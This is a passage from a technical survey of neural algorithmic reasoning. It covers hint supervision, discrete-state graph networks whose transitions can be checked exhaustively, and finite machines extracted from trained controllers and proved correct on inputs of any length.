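Hints are harder to defend because there is evidence that they don't reliably make networks more accurate. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*. They found that a simple, untuned processor without hints did better on larger inputs than the benchmark's tuned networks with hints.

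Rodionov and Prokhorenkova improved the version without hints. They noticed that removing hints usually also removes the loop that decodes them and feeds them back into the network. They kept this loop but let the network learn what to pass through it. Their network outscored one trained with standard hints on 14 of 18 tasks. An auditor can still find where the hints used to be, but the values there no longer have an agreed meaning.

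Other ways of using hints can work much better than predicting them. Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, start from the observation that many changes to the input should not affect a given step. Bubble sort compares only two items at a time, so changing any other item should leave the current step as it was. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, uses the hints to identify such cases and trains the network to respond to them in the same way. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared the approaches on inputs of 64 items:

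| Task | Hints as targets | No hints, loop kept | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 85.3% | 89.7% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 66.4% | 76.8% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5% | 42.2% | 72.2% |

Strongly connected components are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. The hints evidently contain useful information, but training a network to reproduce them is a poor way to teach it that information. The best sorting result in the study, 98.7%, came from a network with no hints and an extra training term.

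The pattern is similar in *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026), which reports the highest recent average on the benchmark, 96.6%. Its network keeps a vector for every pair of nodes instead of every node. Hints raised the score on depth-first search from 75.1% to 100% but lowered it on binary search from 94.5% to 24.7%. On nine tasks, the version with hints ran out of memory. The networks with hints had eight layers, while those without had between 32 and 80, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hints.

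The average also combines results from both kinds of network, such as the result with hints for depth-first search and the result without hints for binary search. An auditor who wanted a decoded trace for every task would have to accept lower scores on some tasks and would have no network to audit on others.

### Compiled and trained networks side by side

Comparing a network's hints with the reference algorithm shows whether its reports are right, but not whether its internal calculations match the algorithm's. Saldyt and Kambhampati made it possible to check the calculations too by compiling graph algorithms in *Mind The Gap*. The compiled versions show what the internal steps of a trained network of the same kind would look like if it ran the algorithm.

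The trained networks had mean scores of 94.8% on breadth-first search, 86.6% on Bellman–Ford and 11.8% on depth-first search. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one layer of neighbours at a time. In Bellman–Ford, the shortest-path method described earlier, each node keeps the smallest total distance it receives. Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness in two ways and found only a weak link between faithfulness and accuracy, so a good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence that a network follows the intended steps.

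They hypothesise that training works best for parallel algorithms, which can do many steps at once. This would explain the gap between the two searches, because breadth-first search can update a whole layer of nodes together, while depth-first search has to finish one branch before it starts the next.

Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, had already tested a related idea by giving networks hints from different algorithms for the same job. For sorting, they compared bubble sort with odd–even transposition sort, which compares many neighbouring pairs at once and swaps all those that are out of order. These are the scores for one common type of processor:

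| Job | Hints from a sequential algorithm | Hints from a parallel algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a sorted list | 79.8% | 100% |
| Sorting | 34.5% | 52.4% |
| Strongly connected components | 34.0% | 75.0% |

The results support the hypothesis, though each is an average of only three runs, and the parallel sorting score had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The parallel algorithms also have shorter traces, so errors have fewer steps over which to build up. Engelmayer and colleagues found that their measure of how efficiently an algorithm uses the network was only loosely related to the scores.

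Computer scientists regard the usual form of depth-first search as inherently sequential, yet ForgetNet scored 97.1% on it and FloydNet scored 100% with hints. The very low score in Saldyt and Kambhampati's study may therefore be due as much to the network's design as to the algorithm. But in a separate test on random graphs of 160 nodes, FloydNet scored only 26.4% with hints and 60.6% without, so its perfect score at 64 nodes was not evidence that it had learned a general depth-first search.

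### What the hidden vectors contain

Some researchers have bypassed the hint decoder and studied the hidden vectors directly, for example by comparing the vectors from different inputs. The lists 5, 2, 4 and 90, 10, 40 have the same relative order, so any sorting method based on comparisons should take the same steps on both. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova took an item's vector from one list in such a pair, found the closest vector from the other list, and checked whether the two items had the same rank.

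In the network without hints, the vectors mostly matched, which suggests that they reflect an item's rank more than its size. The extra training term that gave the best sorting score rewards this similarity, and with it the vectors matched sooner and more reliably. This result helps explain how the network represents a list, but it can't show whether the network uses insertion sort, bubble sort or the one-round shortcut, because all three depend only on relative order.

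Researchers can also try to put more information into the vectors. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) argues that the simple encoders in most networks may lose information that the algorithm needs. It adds a reconstruction task to training and reports better results for existing processors on standard benchmarks. Vectors that hold more information may also be easier to decode.

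In FloydNet, Yu and colleagues decoded the layers of a network that finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The standard algorithm reads the list once and keeps updating the best stretch so far, and the network's layers went through a similar sequence. They regard this as consistent with a method that updates a state step by step, but say it does not establish that the network faithfully executes the standard algorithm.

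Stronger evidence comes from finding the connections that produce the answer and removing them. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, did this with a network trained to carry out two rounds of Bellman–Ford. One round updates each node's distance d(v) from its neighbours' distances and the lengths w of the connecting edges:

d′(v) = minᵤ (d(u) + w(u, v))

The network's processor also takes a minimum over neighbours, so it only had to learn the addition. He and colleagues trained it on graphs of up to six nodes, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on graphs of up to 200. To find the important connections, they estimated how much each connection contributes when the input changes, then kept the strongest, along with complete paths from input to output.

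With only ten of its 18,240 connections, the network had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the 0.0578 it had with all of them. Without those ten, the error rose above 21,000. Earlier theory had also predicted that this algorithm needs at least ten connections, so this trained network does appear to run the intended steps.

He and colleagues then trained a network to do a second job at the same time, which was to report whether each node can be reached from the start in two steps. Breadth-first search would answer this by marking the start and spreading the mark to its neighbours. The network got every test case right, on graphs far larger than those in training. But its connections were almost identical to those for Bellman–Ford, and it calculated reachability like this:

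score = 2.6463 − 0.2927d

Here d is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. The score is positive, meaning "reachable", when d is below about 9. Unreached nodes start with a distance of 1,000, so they get a strongly negative score. The network had not learned breadth-first search. By this formula, it would misclassify a reachable node whose d is above that threshold, an error that the large test set did not expose.

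Such clean results may be limited to small, sparse networks. He and colleagues also studied one network trained on seven graph algorithms, which scored only 36.4% on depth-first search. They found small sets of connections, each less than 1% of the total, that accounted for much of its behaviour. The sets for related algorithms overlapped a lot, but the researchers did not turn them into a formula that a person could check.

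### Making the answer depend on the report

A correctly decoded hint shows that the hidden vectors contained that state at that step. As with a decoded memory cell, an experimenter has to change the state to find out whether the answer depends on it.

We can test whether a network uses the intermediate states it reports by changing one of them. When insertion sort runs on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, the first three items are in the order 2, 4, 5 just before it inserts the 3. Suppose we change the reported order to 4, 2, 5. Insertion sort compares the 3 with the items on its left, moves it past the 5 and stops at the 2, which gives 4, 2, 3, 5. A network that continues from the reported state should return the same list. If it still returns 2, 3, 4, 5, it is getting the order from somewhere else, which is evidence that the trace does not show how it sorts.

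Another option is to design the network so that it has to use what it reports. Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, put a layer of named concepts between the hidden vectors and the output. For breadth-first search, each node has two concepts, "has been visited" and "has visited neighbours". The network is trained to predict these concepts, and the output decoder receives only the predictions.

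Because the output depends only on the concepts, Georgiev and colleagues could extract logical rules from the decoder's weights. For breadth-first search, the rules they were looking for are short:

- If a node has visited neighbours, mark it as visited.
- Continue as long as some unvisited node has a visited neighbour.

The extracted rules reportedly also worked on graphs five times larger than those in training. People must choose suitable concepts in advance, and the method cannot express shortest-path algorithms because their rules require arithmetic as well as logic.

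The concepts determine each step's output, but the network of Georgiev and colleagues still passes its hidden vectors to the next step, so information can get there without appearing in any concept. Removing those vectors, as in ForgetNet, would prevent this. But each concept is a number between 0 and 1, so its decimals could still carry information that an auditor would miss by recording only "yes" or "no".

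## Restricting a trained network to a finite set of states

A network that must choose exactly one state from a finite list at every step cannot carry hidden information in decimals. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova took this approach in 2025 with Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning, a graph network trained on hints. It can take so few different steps that a person can test all of them.

### States, messages and numbers

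After each step, a discrete bottleneck replaces every node's vector with one from a fixed list. For breadth-first search, the list could be as short as "visited" and "not visited". The replacement removes small errors in the vector, much as Loom's last layer removes copying errors by rounding every bit.

The network uses hard attention, so each node receives a message only from its highest-scoring neighbour. By contrast, the benchmark's usual processor can mix several messages into one that matches none of them.

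Numbers such as edge lengths stay outside the state vectors. The network can use them to break ties between neighbours with equal scores, and it can move, increment or add them. The discrete states determine which of these operations it applies.

A simplified shortest-path search in this style runs on four nodes, with connections S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, B–A of length 2 and A–C of length 3. Each node is either reached or unreached, and stores a distance that starts at 0. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, at length 0.

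Attention always scores reached neighbours above unreached ones. If several neighbours tie for the top score, the node picks the one with the smallest sum of stored distance and edge length. If the chosen neighbour is reached, the node becomes reached and stores that sum. Otherwise the node doesn't change.

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | reached, 0 | unreached, 0 | unreached, 0 | unreached, 0 |
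| Step 1 | reached, 0 | reached, 4 | reached, 1 | unreached, 0 |
| Step 2 | reached, 0 | reached, 3 | reached, 1 | reached, 7 |
| Step 3 | reached, 0 | reached, 3 | reached, 1 | reached, 6 |

At step 1, A selects S because B's state is "unreached" and its distance of 0 is only a placeholder. Comparing the sums alone would wrongly favour B, since the sum is 0 + 2 = 2 through B and 0 + 4 = 4 through S. By step 2, B has a real distance of 1, and A switches to the shorter route through B.

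In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026), the network learns one step at a time. At each step it receives the true state from the reference algorithm as input, and no gradient passes between steps. The usual drawback of this method, called teacher forcing, is that the trained network has to run on its own states, which may be wrong. That drawback disappears if the network gets every transition right, because its own states are then the true ones.

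### Testing every transition

A graph can have any number of nodes, but the node in the example can only ever face four situations:

| Node | Chosen neighbour | New state | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached | Unreached | Unreached | Keep |
| Unreached | Reached | Reached | Store the sum |
| Reached | Reached | Reached | Store the sum |
| Reached | Unreached | Cannot occur | – |

The last case cannot occur because a reached node always has at least one reached neighbour, itself. An auditor can feed each of the other three combinations to the trained network and compare the result with the table. Larger algorithms have more combinations, but still a finite number. For example, ten node states and two edge states give 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations.

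The attention block needs a separate check because it has to choose correctly among any number of neighbours. Its scores depend only on discrete states, so the auditor can list the score for every combination of states. The highest score in a group beats every other score in pairwise comparisons, so if the scores rank the possible states correctly in pairs, the node will choose correctly whether it has two neighbours or 1,600. Neighbours in the same state, over edges in the same state, get identical scores, so the choice between them depends on the numbers. The check would also catch two states that should have equal scores but have slightly different ones.

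Soft attention has no such guarantee. Suppose the right neighbour scores 5 points higher than all the others. With 16 candidates, a softmax gives it 91% of the weight, but with 1,600 candidates it gets only 8%.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured this effect on the task of finding the highest-priority item in a set. One network trained with a soft count was right on 42% of sets of 4,096 items, and on at least 99.96% when it used hard choices with the same weights. Hard choices helped much less in another network, whose scores were slightly wrong because it had learned a different small offset for each class of item. It reached only 36.3% on sets of the same size. Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning avoids this problem by comparing the numbers directly instead of learning a score for them.

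If every transition and every attention choice is right, we can prove by induction that the network follows the algorithm on graphs of any size, because the starting states are correct and each correct set of states leads to another. The bottleneck and the single message keep the number of cases finite, as recursion did when Cai and colleagues used the same reasoning for recursive programs.

The proof shows that the network matches the transition table. Someone still has to prove that the table describes a correct algorithm, for example with a loop invariant. The proof also assumes that the fixed operations on numbers are exact, although computers round very large or very precise values. As with the recursive programs, the check has to be repeated after retraining.

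Testing every input gives a narrower guarantee, as Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) show in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained transformers that become readable Python programs, including one that counts how often each value appears in a list. This program passed every sampled test but failed on a list of seven 4s. It counted them correctly but could only output answers up to six, because no training example had required a seven.

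Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, retrained the network five times, and tested it on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. Every answer was correct. These tests prove nothing about longer lists, whereas checking the network's transitions covers lists of every length.

Some guarantees for larger graphs don't require discrete states. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, choose training examples so that every possible input, of any size, lies within a distance r of one of them. They also limit how fast the network's output can change. If the network changes by at most M per unit of distance, the correct answer by at most M*, and the training error is at most e, then for every input:

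error ≤ Mr + e + M*r

With M = M* = 2, r = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the error in the answer is at most 0.45. This bound suits algorithms that calculate numbers, but it does not establish which steps the network takes.

The training data can also determine which step a very simple network carries out. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a one-layer network with perfect accuracy on eight chosen examples must carry out a step of Bellman–Ford. Its weights must combine to multiply each distance and edge length by 1 and add nothing else.

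### Results on larger graphs

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their discrete networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes. The networks scored 100% on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

Ordinary graph networks can look almost as good if one counts individual nodes. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, built a benchmark with test graphs up to 100 times the size of the training graphs. These are the results of their three baseline networks for breadth-first search on random graphs of 1,600 nodes:

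| Network | Training | Nodes right | Whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | No hints | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| PGN | No hints | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| RecGNN | No hints | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| GIN | Hints | 86.5% | 0.0% |
| PGN | Hints | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| RecGNN | Hints | 98.6% | 0.0% |

A network that gets 99.2% of nodes right still gets about 13 wrong on average in a 1,600-node graph. The baselines did much worse on graphs made by connecting nearby points in a plane, where a search takes more steps. On graphs of this kind with 1,600 nodes, they got between 34% and 56% of the nodes right. Half of these networks had access to hints, so the discrete design's advantage cannot come from hints alone.

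Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found a more specific failure in networks with continuous hidden vectors. They trained one design 23 times on breadth-first search. Six of the networks reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected. After several correct steps, they marked distant nodes as reached before the search had reached them. Resetting the hidden vector every four steps fixed the problem in five of the six.

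The researchers also tested a version that kept no hidden vector and passed only a yes-or-no mark for each node to the next step. All 23 training runs were perfect on the deep graphs, but on random graphs of 800 nodes the networks got only 69% of the nodes right on average. These networks also received each node's number of neighbours as a numerical input, and on the large graphs this number was often higher than almost any in training. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed this input from versions that kept a hidden vector, every run was exact on all the test sets. A discrete state therefore does not ensure correct results if unrestricted numbers can still influence the transitions.

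Rounding alone may not help. Mohsenvand reports that Mahdavi and colleagues found no gain from rounding the state to discrete codes in a network trained without hints. Rounding after training can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of the addition networks that Lee and colleagues trained, the soft version got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the discrete program taken from it got only 14.16%. The discrete network of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoids this loss because it learns the discrete transitions directly.

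### When the network has to find its own states

With hints, the designers define what each state means. Without them, the network has to learn useful states from the final answers alone. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design did this poorly, labelling 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on graphs of 64 nodes. A network with k states could track only about k layers of the search.

Breadth-first search needs only two states, however deep the graph is, because a node becomes visited as soon as it has a visited neighbour. The limit of about k layers suggests that the network used a different state for each distance from the start, with one for the starting node, another for its neighbours, and so on. With five states, it would run out after about five layers. Training on small graphs does little to prevent this, and 99% of the graphs in the sample that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi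 used were at most five steps deep.

An auditor could still list every transition of such a network, and the list would show an incorrect algorithm. The states would also have no names, so someone would have to work out what each one meant.

Mohsenvand has since trained a different kind of discrete layer from answers alone. It keeps a state for every pair of items and updates the pair (i, j) by looking at every third item k:

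N(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k)·B(k, j)

A and B are learned tests that return 0 or 1. If both test whether a road joins two places on a map, N is the number of two-road routes from i to j. The layer then compares two such counts and outputs only whether the first is larger and whether they are equal. A yes-or-no test has no slope to train on, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead, but the network always computes with the test's 0-or-1 result.

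This layer learned to find the previous town on every shortest route from training maps at most 15 roads deep. On a map of 250 towns that was 63 roads deep, three trained versions got every town right. Three versions of a similar network that carried real numbers from step to step got 58, 27 and 137 towns right. The comparison slightly favors the discrete layer, because a fixed rule adds up its route lengths. Mohsenvand reports tasks that use this rule separately from those where the network learned everything.

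The layer also learned to answer questions such as "is X an ancestor of Y?" from statements about parents. A language model reads the statements, and the layer links them. After training on at most 16 statements, the layer answered every question correctly with 1,000 statements in all six training runs.

Two finite calculations on the weights can prove such a layer correct for any number of statements. The first tests the answer "no" on one small template with two kinds of people, the descendants of X and everyone else. If the layer answers "no" on the template, it also answers "no" on every set of statements where that is correct, because each such set corresponds to the template. The second calculation, for "yes", checks that the layer can link a chain of any length by joining shorter chains.

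These checks proved correct all 23 layers that had learned the task. The proofs hold if nobody is their own ancestor and the language model has read each statement correctly. So a network can reach a provable set of states without hints, at least on this task. However, the layer needs a state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

### Discrete Neural Insertion Sort

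*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, the September 2026 paper that found signs of a shortcut in the benchmark's sorting network, also presents a discrete replacement called Discrete Neural Insertion Sort. Each node in the replacement is in one of six states. The numbers being sorted stay separate from these states, and a discrete bottleneck limits what passes between steps.

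The network receives comparison bits, which indicate whether one number is smaller than another, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers. It learns gates that control when to swap two items, and these depend on the state as well as the comparison bits. In the list 5, 2, 4, 3, the pairs 5, 2 and 4, 3 are both in the wrong order, but insertion sort should swap 5 and 2 first and 4 and 3 later, so the state has to indicate which pair to handle next.

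Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the network on lists of 16 numbers. Running on its own states, it executed the algorithm perfectly on lists of 16, 64 and 128. Sorting a reversed list of 128 numbers by swapping neighbours takes 8,128 swaps, so even a small error rate per swap would have shown up. These tests still cover only particular lists. Proving that the network works for every length would require checking all the transitions, which should be manageable with six states and yes-or-no comparisons.

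The network learned insertion sort only when its virtual node was trained directly on the correct signal. This node does not represent any item in the list but can pass information to all of them. Insertion sort needs some global information because the end of one insertion determines when the next can begin, possibly far away in the list. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed the direct training, the score fell to 0% at all three lengths, including the training length, so the network had not learned the procedure at all.

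### How much of the algorithm the designers supply

Before training a discrete network with hints, designers must choose the states, record the correct state at every step and decide which operations the network can apply to numbers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also give their network the number of steps, so it doesn't have to learn when to stop. For insertion sort, they supply the comparisons and the global signal too. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that their results show how much knowledge of the algorithm the model and its training may need.

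For a textbook algorithm, the designers might arguably as well write the transition table themselves and compile it. Training then mainly shows that gradient descent can find a correct table, a useful result that many earlier experiments had failed to achieve. A trained network could also, in principle, work alongside other learned parts. However, the guarantee is strongest for algorithms people already know, where they have the least need for a trained network.

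Networks trained without hints can also contain a good deal of human knowledge. Mohsenvand's best average on the 30 CLRS algorithms, using the benchmark's standard inputs, was 97.98%. Mohsenvand used theory to choose between two designs for each task, but made some of the choices after the results were known. With the choices as first registered, the average was 94.77%. A single network trained on all 30 tasks averaged 97.20%, slightly above FloydNet, but it carries real numbers between steps, so the finite checks do not apply to it. The discrete version was right on every test input for nine of the 12 tasks that depend only on comparisons between numbers.

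### What one message cannot carry

Hard attention also limits which algorithms a network can run. Suppose a node should change its state if most of its neighbours are visited. It receives a single message from one visited neighbour, which is the same whether one neighbour is visited or all of them are, so the node cannot tell whether most are. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that attention to a single position can look up one value but cannot add up several.

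The same problem affects averages, and counts such as the number of incoming edges. A network could count its neighbours one at a time by incrementing a number, but this takes one step per neighbour, and the states have to keep track of which neighbours it has already counted. The reference algorithm's trace would also have to include these extra steps.

*Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) gives a formal result about this limit for transformers that read strings of symbols. It shows that transformers whose attention picks one position can recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can handle. This rules out parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The limit applies to a fixed number of layers, so a network that repeats its steps as often as needed can do more. For example,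 the ALTA program described earlier finds parity by processing one more bit in each layer.

Averaging over all the positions that tie for the highest score removes the restriction. If three of a node's five neighbours are visited, the average of their marks is 0.6, which is more than half. Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, compare the options for graph networks. The maximum can show that some neighbour has a property, the mean that a certain share of them do, and the sum that at least a given number do. If each graph size can have its own network, the mean is more powerful than the maximum and less powerful than the sum.

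Averages and sums can take more values as the graph grows, so an auditor cannot list every message a node might receive. Mohsenvand's layer counts any number of items but passes on only the results of comparing the counts. This keeps the state finite, although a proof must still deal with counts of any size. The layer cannot carry a count from one step to the next, and it failed at string matching, which requires this. When Mohsenvand supplied the count as a fixed program, all six training runs were exact.

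## Extracting a finite program from a trained controller and proving it correct

The discrete networks in the previous section choose from a fixed list of states during training. Another approach is to train a continuous controller, extract a finite machine from it and prove that machine correct. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) did this in *Differentiable Exact Learning* for addition, multiplication and an interpreter that runs other programs. Their proofs cover the extracted machines on inputs of any length, but apply to the trained networks only under assumptions that nobody has proved.

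### Learning from visible actions

The controller's external memory is an unlimited two-dimensional grid, with one symbol in each cell. At every step, the controller reads its current cell, writes a symbol there, and then either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops.

The training data come from an expert, a hand-written finite-state machine that uses the schoolbook method. Such a machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state and the action for each combination of state and symbol. A training trace records what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its state. When adding numbers, for example, the expert reads a digit and moves back across blank cells to add it. During that move only the expert's state holds the digit, so that part of the trace doesn't show it, and the controller has to learn to remember it. The recursive traces of Cai and colleagues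 gave more information, because they recorded the subprogram at every step.

The main design is the differentiable finite-state transducer. It keeps a vector h and has three matrices for each symbol x:

h_t = A[x_t]h_{t−1}

write scores = B[x_t]h_{t−1}

move scores = C[x_t]h_{t−1}

Here x_t is the symbol read at step t. The controller performs the write and the move with the highest scores. The update has no ReLU or other nonlinear function.

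A two-number vector is enough to track whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The vector (1, 0) means even and (0, 1) means odd. A[0] leaves the vector unchanged, and A[1] swaps its two entries. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the vector starts at (1, 0) and becomes (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and then (0, 1). When the controller reaches the blank after the string, B turns (0, 1) into a high score for writing 1. A trained controller is unlikely to use such tidy vectors, because applying the same change of coordinates to h and all the matrices doesn't change any of its actions.

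These are the training data and the test limits that the best controllers reached:

| Task | Traces | Longest training input | Parameters | Tested to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |
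| Universal interpreter | 75 | 5 symbols | 4,335 | 500 symbols |

To pass, a controller had to match every one of the expert's writes and moves. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps. Only five of nine training schedules reached the limit on binary addition, and only two of nine reached it on decimal multiplication. Two standard kinds of recurrent network also reached the limits on binary arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on this design.

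The universal interpreter simulates Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer with a finite-state control and an unlimited tape. The grid holds a table describing the machine to simulate, with the machine's input below it. The traces came from five programs. The controller then used the same weights to run those five and five new ones, including programs that reverse or copy a string.

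The interpreter also has three bookmark symbols, which let it jump between the program and the tape. A bookmark covers the symbol in its cell, and the environment restores that symbol when the bookmark moves. The visible grid therefore doesn't show the whole memory, so the correctness proof also has to track the covered symbols.

### Two ways to recover the states

A controller that stores h as 11 ordinary 32-bit numbers is already a finite machine, but it has about 10¹⁰⁶ possible states. The goal of extraction is to find a much smaller machine that behaves the same way.

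One method clusters the vectors. Papazov and colleagues let the trained controller run on its own, record every h, and link any two vectors closer than a chosen distance. Each linked group becomes a state. Suppose the parity controller produces (0.98, 0.03), (1.01, −0.02) and (0.02, 0.99). With a distance of 2, all three fall into one group. But on a blank, the controller writes 0 from the first two vectors and 1 from the third. A single state can't do both, so the procedure halves the distance to 1 and starts again. The third vector then forms its own group, which resolves the conflict.

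Each group must also lead to at most one group on any given symbol. If it leads to two, the procedure merges those two and checks again for conflicts. A transition that never occurred in the recorded runs stays undefined.

The other method uses a softmax version of the controller, in which every column of every matrix adds up to 1. A column of A then gives the probabilities of the next states. After ordinary training, Papazov and colleagues trained for another 5,000 updates with a growing penalty on uncertain columns:

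penalty = 1 − Σp²

The penalty is 0.42 for the column (0.7, 0.3), 0.02 for (0.99, 0.01) and 0 for (1, 0). Taking the largest entry in each column gives an ordinary transition table with no missing entries. With either method, a standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

| Task | States in the expert | Extracted by clustering | Extracted by sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
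| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Universal interpreter | 15 | 44 | 28 |

The extracted machines are larger than the experts because they divide the work among their states differently. For example, the addition expert uses one state to carry a 1 back to its column and add it, while the clustered machine uses three. An auditor therefore cannot match the two tables state by state.

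### What the eight proofs establish

Each extracted machine in the table has its own proof, which must show that the expert's method is correct and that the machine always acts as the expert does.

For addition, the first part depends on an invariant. The expert takes the digits of the second number from right to left and adds each to a running total. After k digits, the total equals the first number plus the value of those k digits. For 11 + 101 in binary (3 + 5), the total starts at 3, becomes 4, stays at 4, and then becomes 8.

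The second part divides the expert's work into phases, such as "walking left with a 1". Binary addition has 27 of them. Each phase pairs a state of the expert with one or more states of the extracted machine and lists the symbols that the two could read there. For example, when the expert adds a carried 1 to a 0, both machines must write 1 and move down. When it adds the carried 1 to another 1, both must write 0 and move left to carry. Either way, they must also end in states that the next phase pairs together. If all these conditions hold, two machines that start on the same grid take the same actions for as long as they run.

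The clustered binary-addition machine needs 50 such checks and the decimal-multiplication machine 1,509. Computer programs verified all 2,530 checks across the eight proofs. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs. Papazov and colleagues checked the rest of the reasoning themselves, including the invariants and the argument that the phases cover every situation a valid input can produce. The automatic checks would not catch a missing phase, because they test only the situations on the list.

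Both the clustered and the sharpened interpreter correctly simulate every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank, on non-empty binary inputs of any length. The sharpened interpreter also handles empty inputs. The theorem for the clustered interpreter excludes them because that interpreter has no transition for a blank in its first step.

### Why longer tests cannot replace the proofs

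Papazov and colleagues built an incorrect addition machine that matches the expert on every training-length input. It has 14 states, three more than the expert, and uses the extra ones to count the digits of the first number. It adds correctly if there are at most three digits, but stops at a fourth without finishing the sum, so it fails on 1111 + 1. Even traces of all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits each would not distinguish this machine from the expert. A similar multiplication machine, with 38 states, stops at the sixth digit.

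Some of the trained softmax controllers were large enough to represent these wrong machines, but five of the six larger ones still passed the long tests on each task. Gradient descent evidently tends to find rules that also work on longer inputs, but nobody has explained why, and the training data do not guarantee it.

A controller that passes a test on long random inputs can still fail on other inputs of the same length. In one set of runs, all nine binary-addition controllers matched the expert on ten random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers. Only five also passed when each 5,000-digit number repeated a single digit, which can produce very long carries.

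One might hope to calculate a length beyond which no new errors can appear. For two finite-state machines that simply read a string, there is a general method for deciding whether they always agree. With an unlimited grid there is not, and Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers. The proof uses the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops:

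- Take any program. Build two controllers that both simulate it for n steps when their input has length n.
- If the program has stopped within those n steps, the controllers finish with different actions. Otherwise they behave identically.
- The controllers therefore agree on all inputs exactly when the program never stops.
- If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient test length, running both controllers on every input up to that length would reveal whether the program ever stops, which is impossible.

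The theorem rules out a general method but allows proofs about particular controllers. The eight proofs are examples, and each needed an argument about the specific algorithm.

### From the extracted machine back to the network

A proof about an extracted machine applies to the network only if the machine and the network always take the same actions. For the clustered machines, this requires that no further run of the network would change the extracted graph. The evidence for this is uneven. For binary addition, the graph stopped changing at the fourth of 100 recorded runs. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000, so only about the last 130 runs support the assumption.

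For the sharpened machines, the assumption is about probability that leaks into the wrong states. Papazov and colleagues prove that the network takes the right action at every step if

μ > ε + 2ρ

The margin μ is the smallest amount by which the correct action's score exceeds any other action's score when h is exactly the ideal vector for the right state. The leakage ε is the largest distance between the actual h and that ideal vector, summed over all entries. The last term allows for rounding, which can change each score by up to ρ.

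Suppose the right action scores 0.9 in the right state and the wrong one 0.1, so μ = 0.8. If h puts 0.85 on the right state and 0.15 on a wrong one, then ε = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. With ρ = 0.01, the condition holds, since 0.8 > 0.32. Even if the wrong state puts all its weight on the wrong action, the scores are:

right action: 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765

wrong action: 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.235

If h puts only 0.55 on the right state, the leakage is 0.9 and the condition fails. The right action then scores 0.495 and the wrong one 0.505, so the controller picks the wrong action.

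In the sharpened arithmetic controllers, the largest entry in every column is above 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the margin μ is greater than 0.9999997. Rounding aside, it is enough for h to keep slightly more than half its weight on the right state.

The proof is difficult because ε has to hold for runs of any length. If each step leaked 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the weight and none of it returned, the correct state would hold only half the weight after about 5.8 million steps, and the longest additions take 50 million. This worst case is probably far too pessimistic. In the sharpened addition machine, eight of the 17 states lead to the same next state when they read a 0, so weight that has leaked into one of them can rejoin the correct path. Longer sharpening also reduced the leaks to the smallest positive numbers that the computer can store. But nobody has proved a limit on the total leakage.

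The assumptions also depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. For the unsharpened controllers, the long tests multiplied many matrices in parallel, while the runs used for clustering applied them one at a time. The two methods can round differently, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. An auditor would need to know which one the deployed controller uses.

### Automata from recurrent networks

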